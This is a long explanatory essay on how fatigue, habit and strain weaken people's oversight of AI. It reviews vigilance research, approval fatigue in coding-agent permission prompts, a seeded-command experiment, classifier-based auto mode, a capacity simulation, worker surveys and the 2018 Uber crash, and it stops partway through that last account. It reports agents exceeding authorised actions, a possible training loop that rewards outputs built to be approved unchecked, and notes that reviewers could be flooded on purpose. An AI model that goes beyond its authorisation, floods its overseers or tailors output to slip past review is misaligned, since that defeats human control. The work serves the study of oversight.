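# Fatigue and Emotional Strain in Human Oversight of AI

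## Why watching and judging get worse with time

Human oversight of AI gives a person, the overseer, the job of catching an AI system's errors or harmful acts. Some overseers approve or reject actions one at a time, such as when an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) asks to delete a folder or send a payment. Others watch a system while it runs and step in when it goes wrong, as the safety driver in a self-driving test car does. Reviewers read a system's output, such as a medical summary or a block of code, before anyone relies on it. Red-teamers converse with a system, sometimes for hours, and try to provoke it into behaving badly so that its makers can find the faults.

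The law also relies on human overseers. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As of December 2026, this duty does not yet apply. A 2026 amendment postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and policing (Orrick's *EU AI Act Update*, 2026), and to August 2028 for products under Annex I (the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*).

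Most human oversight of AI requires people to stay alert and judge well for long periods when usually nothing is wrong. Psychologists began studying this in the 1940s, and the basic findings still come from studies of people watching dials, lights and screens.

### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airmen used radar to search for German submarines on long flights over the Bay of Biscay. They were well trained and had strong reasons to look carefully, but the longer a watch went on, the more they missed the blips that indicated submarines. Warm (1993) recounts in *Vigilance and Target Detection* how the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

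Mackworth built a laboratory stand-in for the radar screen and published the results in 1948. *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev) describes a six-inch pointer that moved round a plain white face, one equal step every second. Twelve times in twenty minutes, or about once in a hundred movements, the pointer skipped a step, and the participant had to report it. Some participants watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour rest between them. Participants missed markedly more skips after the first half-hour, and their performance stayed at that lower level unless they rested, in which case it recovered fully. Warm puts the loss at about 10 percent after thirty minutes, with a slower decline over the rest of the two hours.

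Two other versions of the experiment are less well known. In one, participants watched the clock for two hours while also waiting for a telephone message. Waiting made them worse overall, but their detections rose sharply when the message came after an hour and urged them to try harder. The encouragement may have caused the rise, or the interruption may have. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, class the call with the rest break as an interruption, but the experiment's design can't separate the two explanations. In the other version, a second display showed an aircraft entering a danger zone, where participants knew in advance to expect more signals, but this warning made no difference.

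The longer people work at one task without a break (their "time on task"), the less they detect or the more slowly they respond. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement.

Klein and Feltmate reproduce curves from three laboratories that show detection declining over time, all with about thirty signals an hour. In one, observers went from detecting roughly 85% of signals to 75%. In the other two, they began around 70% and ended just above 50%, after 80 minutes in one and 120 in the other. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, compared 37 studies of simple visual signals and found only a small loss for stationary signals, essentially complete after about 35 minutes. Teichner partly attributed the larger losses with moving signals to tired eyes. He also complained that few experimenters had established how well their participants could detect the signal when fresh, which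 leaves the starting point of many of these curves in doubt.

Later work on real occupations suggests that performance starts to decline earlier, if anything. Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026), in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, cite a review that found performance falling within 5 to 15 minutes in military, healthcare, nuclear, air traffic and lifeguarding work. They acknowledge that experienced operators can sometimes compensate.

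Some oversight jobs differ from Mackworth's clock test, in which the skip lasted only an instant and anyone who glanced away missed it. *Determining the Optimal Time on X-ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers* (Speed, Silva and colleagues, 2015) contrasts that with inspection, where the item waits until the inspector has decided and a moment's inattention only causes a delay. The paper reports that in inspection tasks the decrement sometimes appears within minutes, sometimes much later and sometimes never. Watching an agent act in real time is close to Mackworth's task, but approving requests that stay on the screen until answered is closer to inspection, and nobody should quote the half-hour figure for that job without measuring it.

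### Rival explanations

Researchers agree much more about the decrement than about its cause. One influential account, dating to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's work in 1973, treats attention as a limited supply that continuous work uses up. If that is right, people should find watching exhausting even when it looks easy, and their performance should fall more steeply at a faster pace. The evidence on pace fits, since Warm reports that people do worse when harmless events come quickly, even when the share of events that are signals stays the same. The evidence on recovery fits less well. Sharpe and Tyndall, in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, note that the decline starts very early and that a brief break reverses it very quickly, neither of which one would expect if the supply drained slowly.

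Others blame monotony. Robertson and colleagues proposed in 1997 that repetition turns a watcher's responses into a habit, so that the person keeps responding without fully paying attention. On this view, watching should feel undemanding, absent-minded people should do worst, and performance should decline less on more complex tasks. Results on complex tasks are mixed. Warm describes experiments in which people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours and their performance declined little or not at all, though they missed many signals throughout. In another experiment he describes, people monitored three displays and their performance declined from the first signal.

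More recently, Thomson and colleagues (2015) proposed that the decline comes from weakening executive control, the ability to hold attention on a chosen task and suppress competing thoughts. As this control weakens, the person has as much attention as before, but more of it drifts to unrelated thoughts. If so, mind-wandering should increase with time on task, and better strategies for staying on the goal should slow the decline. Sharpe and colleagues doubt the prediction about strategies. They argue that if strategies could reliably offset the decline at work, decades of field results would look different.

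People may also save effort on purpose, or nearly so. Kurzban and colleagues suggested in 2013 that the mind keeps comparing the value of the current task with that of other uses of the same attention. On this account, a watcher who has seen nothing for forty minutes has reason to ease off. Higher stakes should then restore performance, and Mackworth's telephone message seems to be an example, but the radar observers over the Bay of Biscay declined even though their stakes were about as high as possible. Sharpe and colleagues accept that motivation has a real but modest effect on vigilance.

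Grier, Warm and colleagues tested the supply account against the monotony account in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*. They had 64 students act as quality inspectors for 50 minutes. Images of parts appeared twenty times a minute, each for a fifth of a second, and one part in twenty was faulty. Half of the students pressed a key for each faulty part. The other half pressed it for every good part and did not press it for faulty ones, a version that Robertson's group had designed to make responding as mindless as possible. If monotony makes people work mindlessly, the second group should have reported less workload and stress.

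Both groups rated their workload almost identically, near the top of the scale and far above a comparison group that sorted cards. Both also ended up more distressed than the card sorters, and their detections fell over time. These results are good evidence that watching is hard work, but weaker evidence about where attention goes, because the students rated their workload after the watch had ended, and repeatedly bringing a wandering mind back to the task can also be a great strain. After reviewing some 75 years of such experiments, Klein and Feltmate think several causes operate together, in proportions that vary with the task.

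Sharpe and Tyndall argue that perfect vigilance is impossible in principle. They write that attention rises and falls several times a second, that brain networks supporting rest and mind-wandering repeatedly interrupt it, and that people must refresh a goal from time to time to keep it in mind. They conclude that apparent exceptions, such as elite soldiers, experienced meditators and people taking the stimulant modafinil, manage these limits better but don't escape them. They therefore recommend that designers stop trying to train people to overcome these limits and assign continuous monitoring to machines.

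The conclusion about perfection is easy to accept, but employers don't need perfection. They need to know whether a tired overseer misses 1 in 100 harmful acts or 30 in 100, and evidence of split-second fluctuations in attention cannot answer that. Sharpe himself, writing with Horne and Blacker in 2026, says it is still an open empirical question whether a hard ceiling exists. Their narrower claim is better supported and matters more here: watching an automated system for rare, unpredictable failures is about the worst possible fit for human attention, and AI tools tend to leave people with that job.

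### Missing more, or flagging less

Detections can fall for two different reasons, and the number of misses is not enough to tell which. Suppose an overseer reviews 1,000 actions by an AI agent, of which 100 are harmful. (Harmful actions are usually much rarer in real work, and that rarity itself makes people miss a larger share of them.) The hit rate is the share of harmful actions that the overseer flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that the overseer flags.

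Signal detection theory, which psychologists began applying to vigilance in the early 1960s, assumes that each action gives the overseer some impression of wrongness. Harmful actions give a stronger impression on average than harmless ones, but the strength varies within each group, following two bell curves that overlap. Sensitivity, or d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations, and it measures how well the overseer can tell harmful actions from harmless ones. The criterion is how strong the impression must be before the overseer flags the action.

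To find d′, one converts each rate into its position on a bell curve, written z, and subtracts:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

An overseer with a 90% hit rate (z = 1.28) and a 10% false alarm rate (z = −1.28) has a d′ of 1.28 − (−1.28) = 2.56. The examples below show this overseer when fresh and in two states the same person might be in some hours later.

| State of the overseer | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | Criterion, in standard deviations above the average harmless action | Harmful actions caught, of 100 | Harmless actions flagged, of 900 |
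|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 1.28 | 90 | 90 |
| More reluctant to flag | 70% | 2% | 2.58 | 2.05 | 70 | 18 |
| Less able to tell | 70% | 10% | 1.81 | 1.28 | 70 | 90 |

Catches drop from 90 to 70 in both tired states, so a manager who counts only catches cannot tell which state an overseer is in. The reluctant overseer can still tell harmful actions from harmless ones as well as before, but needs more evidence before flagging one. The other overseer has become worse at telling them apart, and flags as many harmless actions as before.

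The two problems need different remedies. Reluctant overseers may only need feedback on the problems they missed, an end to penalties for false alarms, or a quicker way to send an action to a colleague. If they return to the old criterion, the hit rate goes back to 90% with about 10% false alarms. An overseer who has lost sensitivity, with a d′ of 1.81, can also catch 90% again by lowering the criterion, but would then wrongly flag about 30% of harmless actions, or 270 of the 900. That person needs a clearer display or a slower pace, or needs to hand over to someone else.

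The earliest studies disagreed. In 1963 Broadbent and Gregory found only that people adopted a stricter criterion for reporting signals as a watch went on, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity. By 1977 Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, judged that the criterion nearly always changes but sensitivity often does not. Where sensitivity fell significantly, it fell by about 20%. One plausible reason for the change in criterion is that people start out expecting too many signals and adjust as few arrive. But in 1995 See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found declining sensitivity in the great majority.

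Klein and Feltmate now attribute part of that decline to the way sensitivity is calculated. In easy tasks people make almost no false alarms. When they grow more reluctant to flag, their hits can fall but their false alarms can barely fall any further, so the calculation shows a loss of sensitivity. Thomson and colleagues demonstrated the effect in 2016 by asking people to pick out words for four-legged animals from a mix of everyday objects and other animals. When they compared responses to the targets with responses to the other animals alone, the criterion still shifted but the loss of sensitivity disappeared. Other researchers have criticized that paper for ignoring much of the earlier literature, and Klein and Feltmate think it goes too far if it means that sensitivity never declines. The same measurement problem applies to AI oversight. An approver who almost never refuses a harmless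 request makes too few false alarms for anyone to calculate d′ with confidence. If a manager tests an overseer by slipping known problems into ordinary work, the test therefore needs to include harmless items that look suspicious as well as harmful ones.

Overseers also sometimes stop paying attention. Suppose the fresh overseer in the table is inattentive for 22% of the session and flags nothing during that time. Hits drop to 70% and false alarms to about 8%, which gives a d′ of 1.94. The overseer now appears both less sensitive and more reluctant to flag, although their performance is unchanged whenever they are paying attention. In 2022, Román-Caballero and colleagues reanalysed a large vigilance study with a method that allows for such lapses, and found that lapses explained the apparent fall in sensitivity. New instructions or a clearer display do little to help an overseer who is not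 looking.

### Four kinds of strain

The discussion so far has covered only strain from time on task, but people commonly use the word "fatigue" for several other things too. Strain from time on task builds up over minutes within a session, and Mackworth's participants recovered from it with half an hour's rest.

Unlike the decline that develops during a watch, the effects of lack of sleep show from the start. Sleep researchers measure them with a reaction test in which participants stop a timer as soon as it appears. Any response slower than half a second counts as a lapse. Klein and Feltmate report moderate to large effects of sleep loss on this test, even in three-minute versions, which are too short for much of a decrement to develop. Night work adds the effect of the body's daily rhythm to any sleep debt, because people must stay alert when the body is readiest for sleep. People short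 of sleep also decline faster during a watch. A ten-minute break does not make up for a lost night of sleep, and a two-hour watch remains unsafe even for someone who slept well.

Emotional labour is managing one's displayed or felt emotions because the job requires it. Examples include a crisis counsellor staying warm and steady with a frightened caller, and a red-teamer playing a cruel or desperate character all afternoon to see how a chatbot responds. The load depends on the gap between what the worker feels and what the role demands, and it can be heavy even when a conversation is short and not monotonous.

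Secondary traumatic stress means trauma symptoms, such as intrusive images, avoidance and being constantly on edge, that come from exposure to other people's suffering. A reviewer can develop it from reading or viewing abusive material without ever meeting a victim. Unlike the effects of time on task, it can persist outside working hours and after the worker leaves the job. It may also disturb sleep, and poor sleep could make detection worse, but each of these claims needs its own evidence.

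Emotional labour and secondary traumatic stress may impair judgment, but distress and error are different outcomes. Researchers and employers must measure them separately, because one may not reveal the other. In an inspection experiment by Grier and colleagues, two groups of students reported the same distress and workload. Yet those who pressed for good parts wrongly rejected 15.8% of them, against 3.0% in the other group, and their detections fell less over time. Grier and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which absent-minded people detected signals as well as anyone else but found the task more demanding.

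## Approving and supervising AI agents

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code provide some of the best evidence on how people approve an AI system's actions, because the software can record each request and each answer. A programmer describes a task to Claude Code in ordinary language, and the agent reads files, edits them and runs commands on the programmer's computer until it has finished. Until recently, it asked for permission by default before most consequential steps, so its users also had to oversee its work.

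### How a permission prompt works

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes the settings that control when Claude Code asks for approval. In manual mode, Claude Code can read files in the project folder freely, but it stops before most actions that edit a file, run a command or reach the network. It shows the proposed command and waits for the user to approve it, refuse it, or tell the software to stop asking about commands of that kind. Users can also write standing rules that allow some commands in advance and forbid others.

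People miss dangerous requests when they approve them without reading them or without understanding them. Engineers call it approval fatigue when scrutiny fades after many routine requests.

Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which a second AI model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes the process. Reading files and editing them inside the project need no review. For all other actions, the classifier receives the action and the user's messages, but not the agent's explanations, which could persuade it to allow a bad action. A fast filter, instructed to err towards blocking, passes or flags each action, and a slower check reasons about the flagged ones before deciding. After a block, the agent looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system turns to the user.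 In current versions, auto mode is the default for new sessions in the terminal and in VS Code.

### What users approve

Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts by Anthropic's count in March 2026. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which the company published that August, put the figure at 97%. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for a whole task before starting it. Anthropic takes this difference as a sign that many people approve individual commands by reflex.

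A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that by itself. If 97 requests in 100 are harmless, a perfect overseer will approve 97 of them. The contrast with plans is more suggestive, since it shows that users do reject some of what the agent proposes. But people reject plans for many reasons besides danger, such as wanting a different design or remembering something they forgot to mention.

Many users choose settings that let agents act without asking for approval each time. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule to allow shell commands, typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. Anthropic counted 5% who allowed every such command and another 43% whose rules were nearly as broad in practice. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off.

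Users who turn off approval prompts miss problems because they have stopped reviewing, not because they are tired. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of the reports, users had let actions run without any prompt. According to the paper, the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. The number of prompts can therefore lead users to stop reviewing before their attention declines.

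### An experiment with 1,053 testers

In the same August article, Anthropic reported an experiment on people who still saw the prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work in a coding environment built for the study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the command did not run anything harmful. Airports use the same method, called a seeded test, on baggage screeners.

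The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier, which blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The company also reported how often the testers and the classifier disagreed, so readers can calculate how often they agreed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
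| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The middle column shows how often testers caught dangerous commands that the classifier missed. Of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, testers refused 6, about 5%. Together, the two checks would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. The same commands seem to have been hard for both the testers and the classifier, although six cases are too few to support a much stronger conclusion.

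The testers also did worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat, so the later commands were probably not harder to recognise.

### How much of the failure was tiredness

The share of testers who refused the dangerous command fell from 17% among those who met it early in the session to 5% among those who met it late. This large relative drop suggests approval fatigue, but it explains only about 4% of the 910 misses, because about 83% of testers missed the command even when they met it early. If all 1,053 testers had performed at that early level, about 179 would have refused the command, 36 more than did. Even among testers who had already seen 50 prompts, most of those who missed the command would probably have missed it at the start.

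The early figure may already reflect some fatigue, because professional testers have spent years clicking through warnings. A rest break can't undo that habit, though.

Tiredness may not explain the whole decline. After 50 harmless prompts, a reviewer has also learned that prompts are nearly always harmless, and may reasonably want much stronger evidence before refusing one. That would be a stricter criterion rather than a loss of sensitivity. Anthropic reported no false alarm rate, so the results don't show how much each contributed. A break may relieve tiredness, but it won't change a reviewer's learned expectation that prompts are harmless.

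Another doubt is whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point in the session, which Anthropic does not say. If it always appeared after half an hour, the testers who had answered 50 prompts by then would be the fastest clickers, who probably read less. The fall from 17% to 5% would then reflect a difference between people rather than a change in any of them. Random placement would remove most of this problem, but only if the analysis also accounted for sessions that never reach 50 prompts. Anthropic also does not report how many testers were in the early and late groups, so the 5% could be based on a small number of people.

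The testers had less reason to be careful than most programmers do, because they were not working on their own projects and would lose nothing if a folder in the study environment was deleted. Programmers with their own work at stake might catch more. But the testers knew that someone was assessing them, which usually makes people more careful, and the commands were clearly dangerous. In March, Anthropic reported its own test on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user had authorised. The classifier missed 17% of them. Some of these cases existed only because an employee had refused the action, which shows that careful people do catch things. Anthropic also said in March that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who manually approves every action with care, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

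The company was also defending a product change, since it published the experiment in the announcement that made auto mode the default. Readers therefore have reason to want the full methods, though the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too wide for modest design flaws to explain. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) similarly accepts that constant confirmation does not lead to safe behaviour, but points out that the classifier still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about defeating prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads.

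Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using data from users who had agreed to share it. An AI model graded each session for harm and for whether the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode. Anthropic's documentation recommends manual mode for sensitive work, so the people using it may have been working on systems where a mistake does more damage.

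### Mistakes that a rested reviewer also makes

If most of the failures happen early, something besides fatigue must cause them, possibly the prompt itself. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* counts 31 reports in which users approved a request that did not tell them enough. Prompts show a command but not its effect on the user's files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains, so even a fully alert user who reads the whole prompt learns almost nothing about the risk.

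Researchers have begun to test better prompts, but in sessions too short to reveal much about tiredness. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), 80 volunteers each made 12 approval decisions using one of four designs, which ranged from a conventional prompt to one that linked the request to earlier actions and their combined consequences. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) had 113 people handle 18 actions in about 11 minutes. Experiments this short can show which design helps a fresh reviewer, but Anthropic's testers showed their lowest rate only after 50 prompts.

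Some mistakes don't show up in the result. For *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) observed a computational biology laboratory where scientists were testing AI agents on ordinary research tasks. One task used video of fruit flies moving while a small light switched on and off. The agent had to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, then average across the flies. Its answer fell within the accepted range, so a reviewer who checked only the answer would have passed it.

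When the team reviewed the agent's steps, they found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the true average. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, described the result as numerically right but methodologically wrong. With another set of flies, the same shortcut could have given a badly wrong answer.

Ryo described another error that is even harder to see. The programming language Python numbers the items in a list from zero, while MATLAB numbers them from one. If an agent moves data between the two languages without adjusting for this, every label shifts by one video frame. The code still runs and the graph still looks plausible. To catch larger errors, Ryo plotted the movement of the fly's left and right front legs, which should swing alternately. The plot takes seconds to read, but a one-frame shift would barely change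 it.

Passi and Singh argue that an overseer needs to know what the system can do and how it fails, see its actions clearly enough, control its behaviour, and have the chance to intervene in time. Designers tend to provide that chance through a pause button or an approval prompt, but neglect the knowledge and visibility that overseers need to use it well. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. They did not measure anyone's alertness or error rate, and their cases come from a single laboratory, whose scientists were looking for faults. The cases still show that oversight can fail when nobody is tired, and that shorter shifts would not expose every fault.

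Expert reviewers may also accept an agent's suggestion because it is reasonable. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports a randomised trial with 50 specialists in working out cause and effect from data. Each specialist analysed a data set with an AI agent and made a policy recommendation. At four points, without the specialists' knowledge, a coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, where chance would give 50%. When they later justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent.

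Following the agent was not an error, since both options were defensible. But overseers are supposed to judge independently, and participants in the trial mostly adopted the agent's judgment, even without a long run of routine approvals. Psychologists use a different term, automation complacency, for when people check a system less because it has usually been right. Passi and Singh warn that this may make very reliable agents harder to oversee than unreliable ones.

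### A model in which more review lets more through

If attention is limited, each request to a reviewer uses up some of what the next request will need. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a simulation of this in June 2026, drawing on earlier work about reviewers who tire. An AI guard gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a chosen threshold run automatically, and the rest go to a human reviewer, so lowering the threshold sends the reviewer more work. The reviewer's reliability follows a formula:

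r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the reviewer's load, the number of requests reviewed so far, and r is the chance of catching a dangerous action at that point. C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of requests they can handle before reliability starts to fall. With a capacity of 25, the chance of catching a dangerous action is 100% up to the 25th request, 80% at the 35th, 50% at the 50th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

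Turan ran this simulated reviewer on 125 actions by coding agents, 83 of which needed approval or blocking. The guard also made mistakes. Dangerous actions could run without review if its threshold was too high, or get past the reviewer if the threshold was so low that the number of requests made the reviewer's reliability collapse. A threshold between these extremes worked best.

| Reviewer's capacity (C) | Share of actions sent to the reviewer at the best setting | Dangerous actions let through at the best setting | Dangerous actions let through when the reviewer gets everything |
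|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 25, sending the reviewer 64% of actions let 42% of the dangerous ones through, while sending every action let 57% through. Reviewing everything was worse in all three cases. When Turan left out the reviewer's fatigue and counted only the guard's errors, with a penalty of 50 for each missed catastrophe and 1 for each false alarm, the policy with the lowest total penalty was to send the reviewer almost everything. A company that ignores fatigue when it designs its approval prompts can therefore choose the setting that tires reviewers most.

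No human reviewer took part. As Turan states, the result follows from the assumed decline, and different assumptions would change the best setting. The actions were also deliberately difficult, and two-thirds were dangerous, whereas nearly all requests in ordinary use are harmless. One person labelled the actions, and the labels are open to dispute. Three AI reviewers with different instructions about caution had an agreement score of 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

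The assumption about the fresh reviewer matters most. Turan assumes that this reviewer catches every dangerous action, which the paper calls optimistic. Two months later, Anthropic's testers caught about 17% early in a session. Turan argues that a more fallible reviewer would let a larger share of dangerous actions through without changing the general shape of the curve. That may be right, but a lower starting rate would change what is worth fixing. A reviewer whose reliability falls from 100% to 20% loses 80 catches in every 100 dangerous actions, so cutting unnecessary requests would help a great deal. A reviewer who falls from 17% to 5% loses only 12. Even if that reviewer never tired, at least 83 in every 100 dangerous actions they received would get through, far more than in the worst row of Turan's table. For people like Anthropic's testers, clearer prompts and a better guard would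 help more than reducing the number of requests.

Real reviewers probably fall between these two extremes. A specialist who receives five unusual requests a day, each with an explanation, may be much closer to Turan's fresh reviewer than a paid tester is. Turan proposes fitting the curve to real people, and Anthropic's early and late figures are a rough start, if the dangerous command was placed at random. If the model is right, anyone who can flood a reviewer with routine requests could also weaken the check deliberately.

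Companies that build agents have moved towards sending people fewer approval requests. In responses to a US government consultation on the security of AI agents, Anthropic and Perplexity both described approval fatigue as a central weakness, and Microsoft argued that only actions with a high impact or an uncertain outcome should go to a human. Singapore's government guidance similarly asks for human approval when an action is high-stakes, irreversible or unusual, or crosses a limit that the user has set. Experienced users seem to adapt their oversight by themselves, without giving it up. In Anthropic's data on deployed agents, they approve more actions automatically than beginners do, but also interrupt the agent more often.

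### "Brain fry"

Even without approval prompts, people still have to read and judge what agents produce. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Many had started building tools to summarise and monitor the agents' work.

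The main evidence on how this kind of work feels comes from a survey of 1,488 full-time workers in the United States by researchers at the Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026). *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* defines "brain fry" as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity, and 14% of the workers who used AI said they had experienced it. People described a buzzing feeling, mental fog, slow decisions and headaches, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026).

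Bedard and colleagues linked oversight to strain more strongly than any other part of AI work. Workers whose AI tasks required a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload than others. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘AI brain fry’ is real*, gives reading and interpreting a model's text as an example of high oversight, and having an agent complete administrative tasks as an example of low oversight. Workers also felt most productive when using three AI tools at once, and less productive with four or more.

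According to The Decoder's *Study warns of "AI Brain Fry" as workers hit cognitive limits*, workers who reported brain fry also reported 33% more decision fatigue and 39% more major errors. Of these workers, 34% intended to leave their job, compared with 25% of the others. Reports of brain fry were most common among marketing staff (26%) and least common among legal staff (6%).

The 39% figure is based on workers' reports of their own mistakes, not a count of errors, so it may overstate or understate the loss of accuracy. People who feel foggy may remember more of their mistakes, and may blame the fog for some that would have happened anyway. Tired people may also miss errors and so report too few.

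The survey also can't establish what caused the strain. People with heavy workloads may supervise more AI tools and feel more exhausted for reasons unrelated to AI. The survey asked about fatigue that results from excessive AI use or oversight, so anyone who answered yes also had to attribute their fatigue to AI. It also asked whether they had ever felt this way, so the 14% includes people who felt it only once. The Decoder adds that the Boston Consulting Group sells advice on adopting AI, though a finding that AI exhausts some workers doesn't obviously promote adoption.

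The survey is useful but rough evidence of harm to workers. It also separates that harm from burnout, which Bedard and colleagues treat as emotional exhaustion from chronic stress. Workers who used AI to replace repetitive tasks had burnout scores 15% lower. The same software could therefore reduce one kind of strain and increase the other, and a general question about wellbeing might miss both changes.

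Anthropic's experiment, by contrast, measured what testers approved but did not report how they felt. Together, the two studies don't show that the people with brain fry are the ones who let dangerous commands through. To test that, researchers would have to measure strain and detections in the same people on the same day.

### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mental fog may clear after a night's sleep, but people who oversee AI can also lose skill over months. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argued that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on a 1983 paper in which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation: the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and so the less prepared the operator is for the machine's rare failures.

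They argue that an agent's user has to pursue a goal of their own and supervise the agent at the same time. The agent produces more material than anyone can follow, so the user falls back on shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan or that code is correct because it passes its tests. The agent also does the work that once kept the user's skills sharp, so in their view the user eventually can't judge the work well, even when rested and trying.

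Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on people's reactions, including their approval of outputs. A tired overseer may approve a confident, fluent summary without checking it. If the developer counts that approval as success, training will favour summaries that are easy to approve without checking, even if no developer intends this. Those summaries then make the next overseer even less careful.

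Some parts of this argument are better supported than others. Four decades of automation research support Bainbridge's irony, and several of the studies that Mitchell and colleagues cite found that people relied too much on AI output. The evidence that supervising agents in particular erodes skill is weaker. It includes programmers' accounts of their own experience and a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with an AI system, which is a different activity from approving an agent's actions. Mitchell and colleagues describe the feedback loop as potential. Each step is plausible, but confirming the loop would require evidence that approvals from tired people changed how a system behaved.

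Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections, including that people will adapt to agents as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine only returns pages for the user to assess, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. They also doubt that people can adapt fast enough when the systems keep changing. The difference between search engines and agents is real, but how quickly people adapt needs to be measured, and Anthropic's finding that experienced users interrupt agents more often suggests that some adaptation is under way.

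Others expect better explanations and records to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these help, but point out that a tired person may not read an explanation, and that a fluent explanation can increase misplaced trust. In the trial by Herdagdelen and colleagues, most specialists later repeated the agent's arguments, which lends some support to that concern.

A more radical objection is that well-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has yet shown this, that laws and safety policies require oversight now, and that training on human preferences cannot replace oversight if the people giving the preferences have stopped checking. In Anthropic's results, however, the classifier did far better than the testers on clearly dangerous commands. Automated checks can take over routine decisions and still leave others to people.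 Mitchell and colleagues recommend such checks for anything that doesn't need human judgment, along with clear limits on what an agent may do alone.

Unlike the makers of smoother software, they want the decisions that remain to take more effort. An overseer might have to record a view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or say what evidence would change their mind. An agent could finish a logical unit of work and present all its changes together, so that the overseer judges them as a whole. They also recommend breaks, rotation between tasks, seeded tests, and regular practice at the underlying work without AI. Of these, only the practice is aimed directly at lost skill.

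Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that some of these measures have drawbacks. People tend to dislike systems that make them think harder, even when those systems reduce overreliance. If an employer tracks how long each review takes, shorter reviews with an unchanged approval rate may indicate fading attention, but the same records can end up in performance evaluations. Overseers who know that a quick approval counts against them can wait a few seconds before clicking.

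## The safety driver in the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

Unlike an AI agent that stops to ask for permission, a self-driving car keeps moving, so the safety driver in a test car has to notice and correct a mistake within seconds. On the night of 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber safety driver did not notice in time, and the car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across the road. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car.

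The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash using video of the driver's face, the car's sensor data and records from her phone. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), can therefore document a failure of human oversight almost second by second.

### The shift and the crash

Rafaela Vasquez, then 44, had worked for Uber's self-driving division since June 2017. The car, a modified Volvo, drove itself along a mapped route. Vasquez had to watch the road and the system, keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency. She also had to record unusual events on a tablet mounted beside her.

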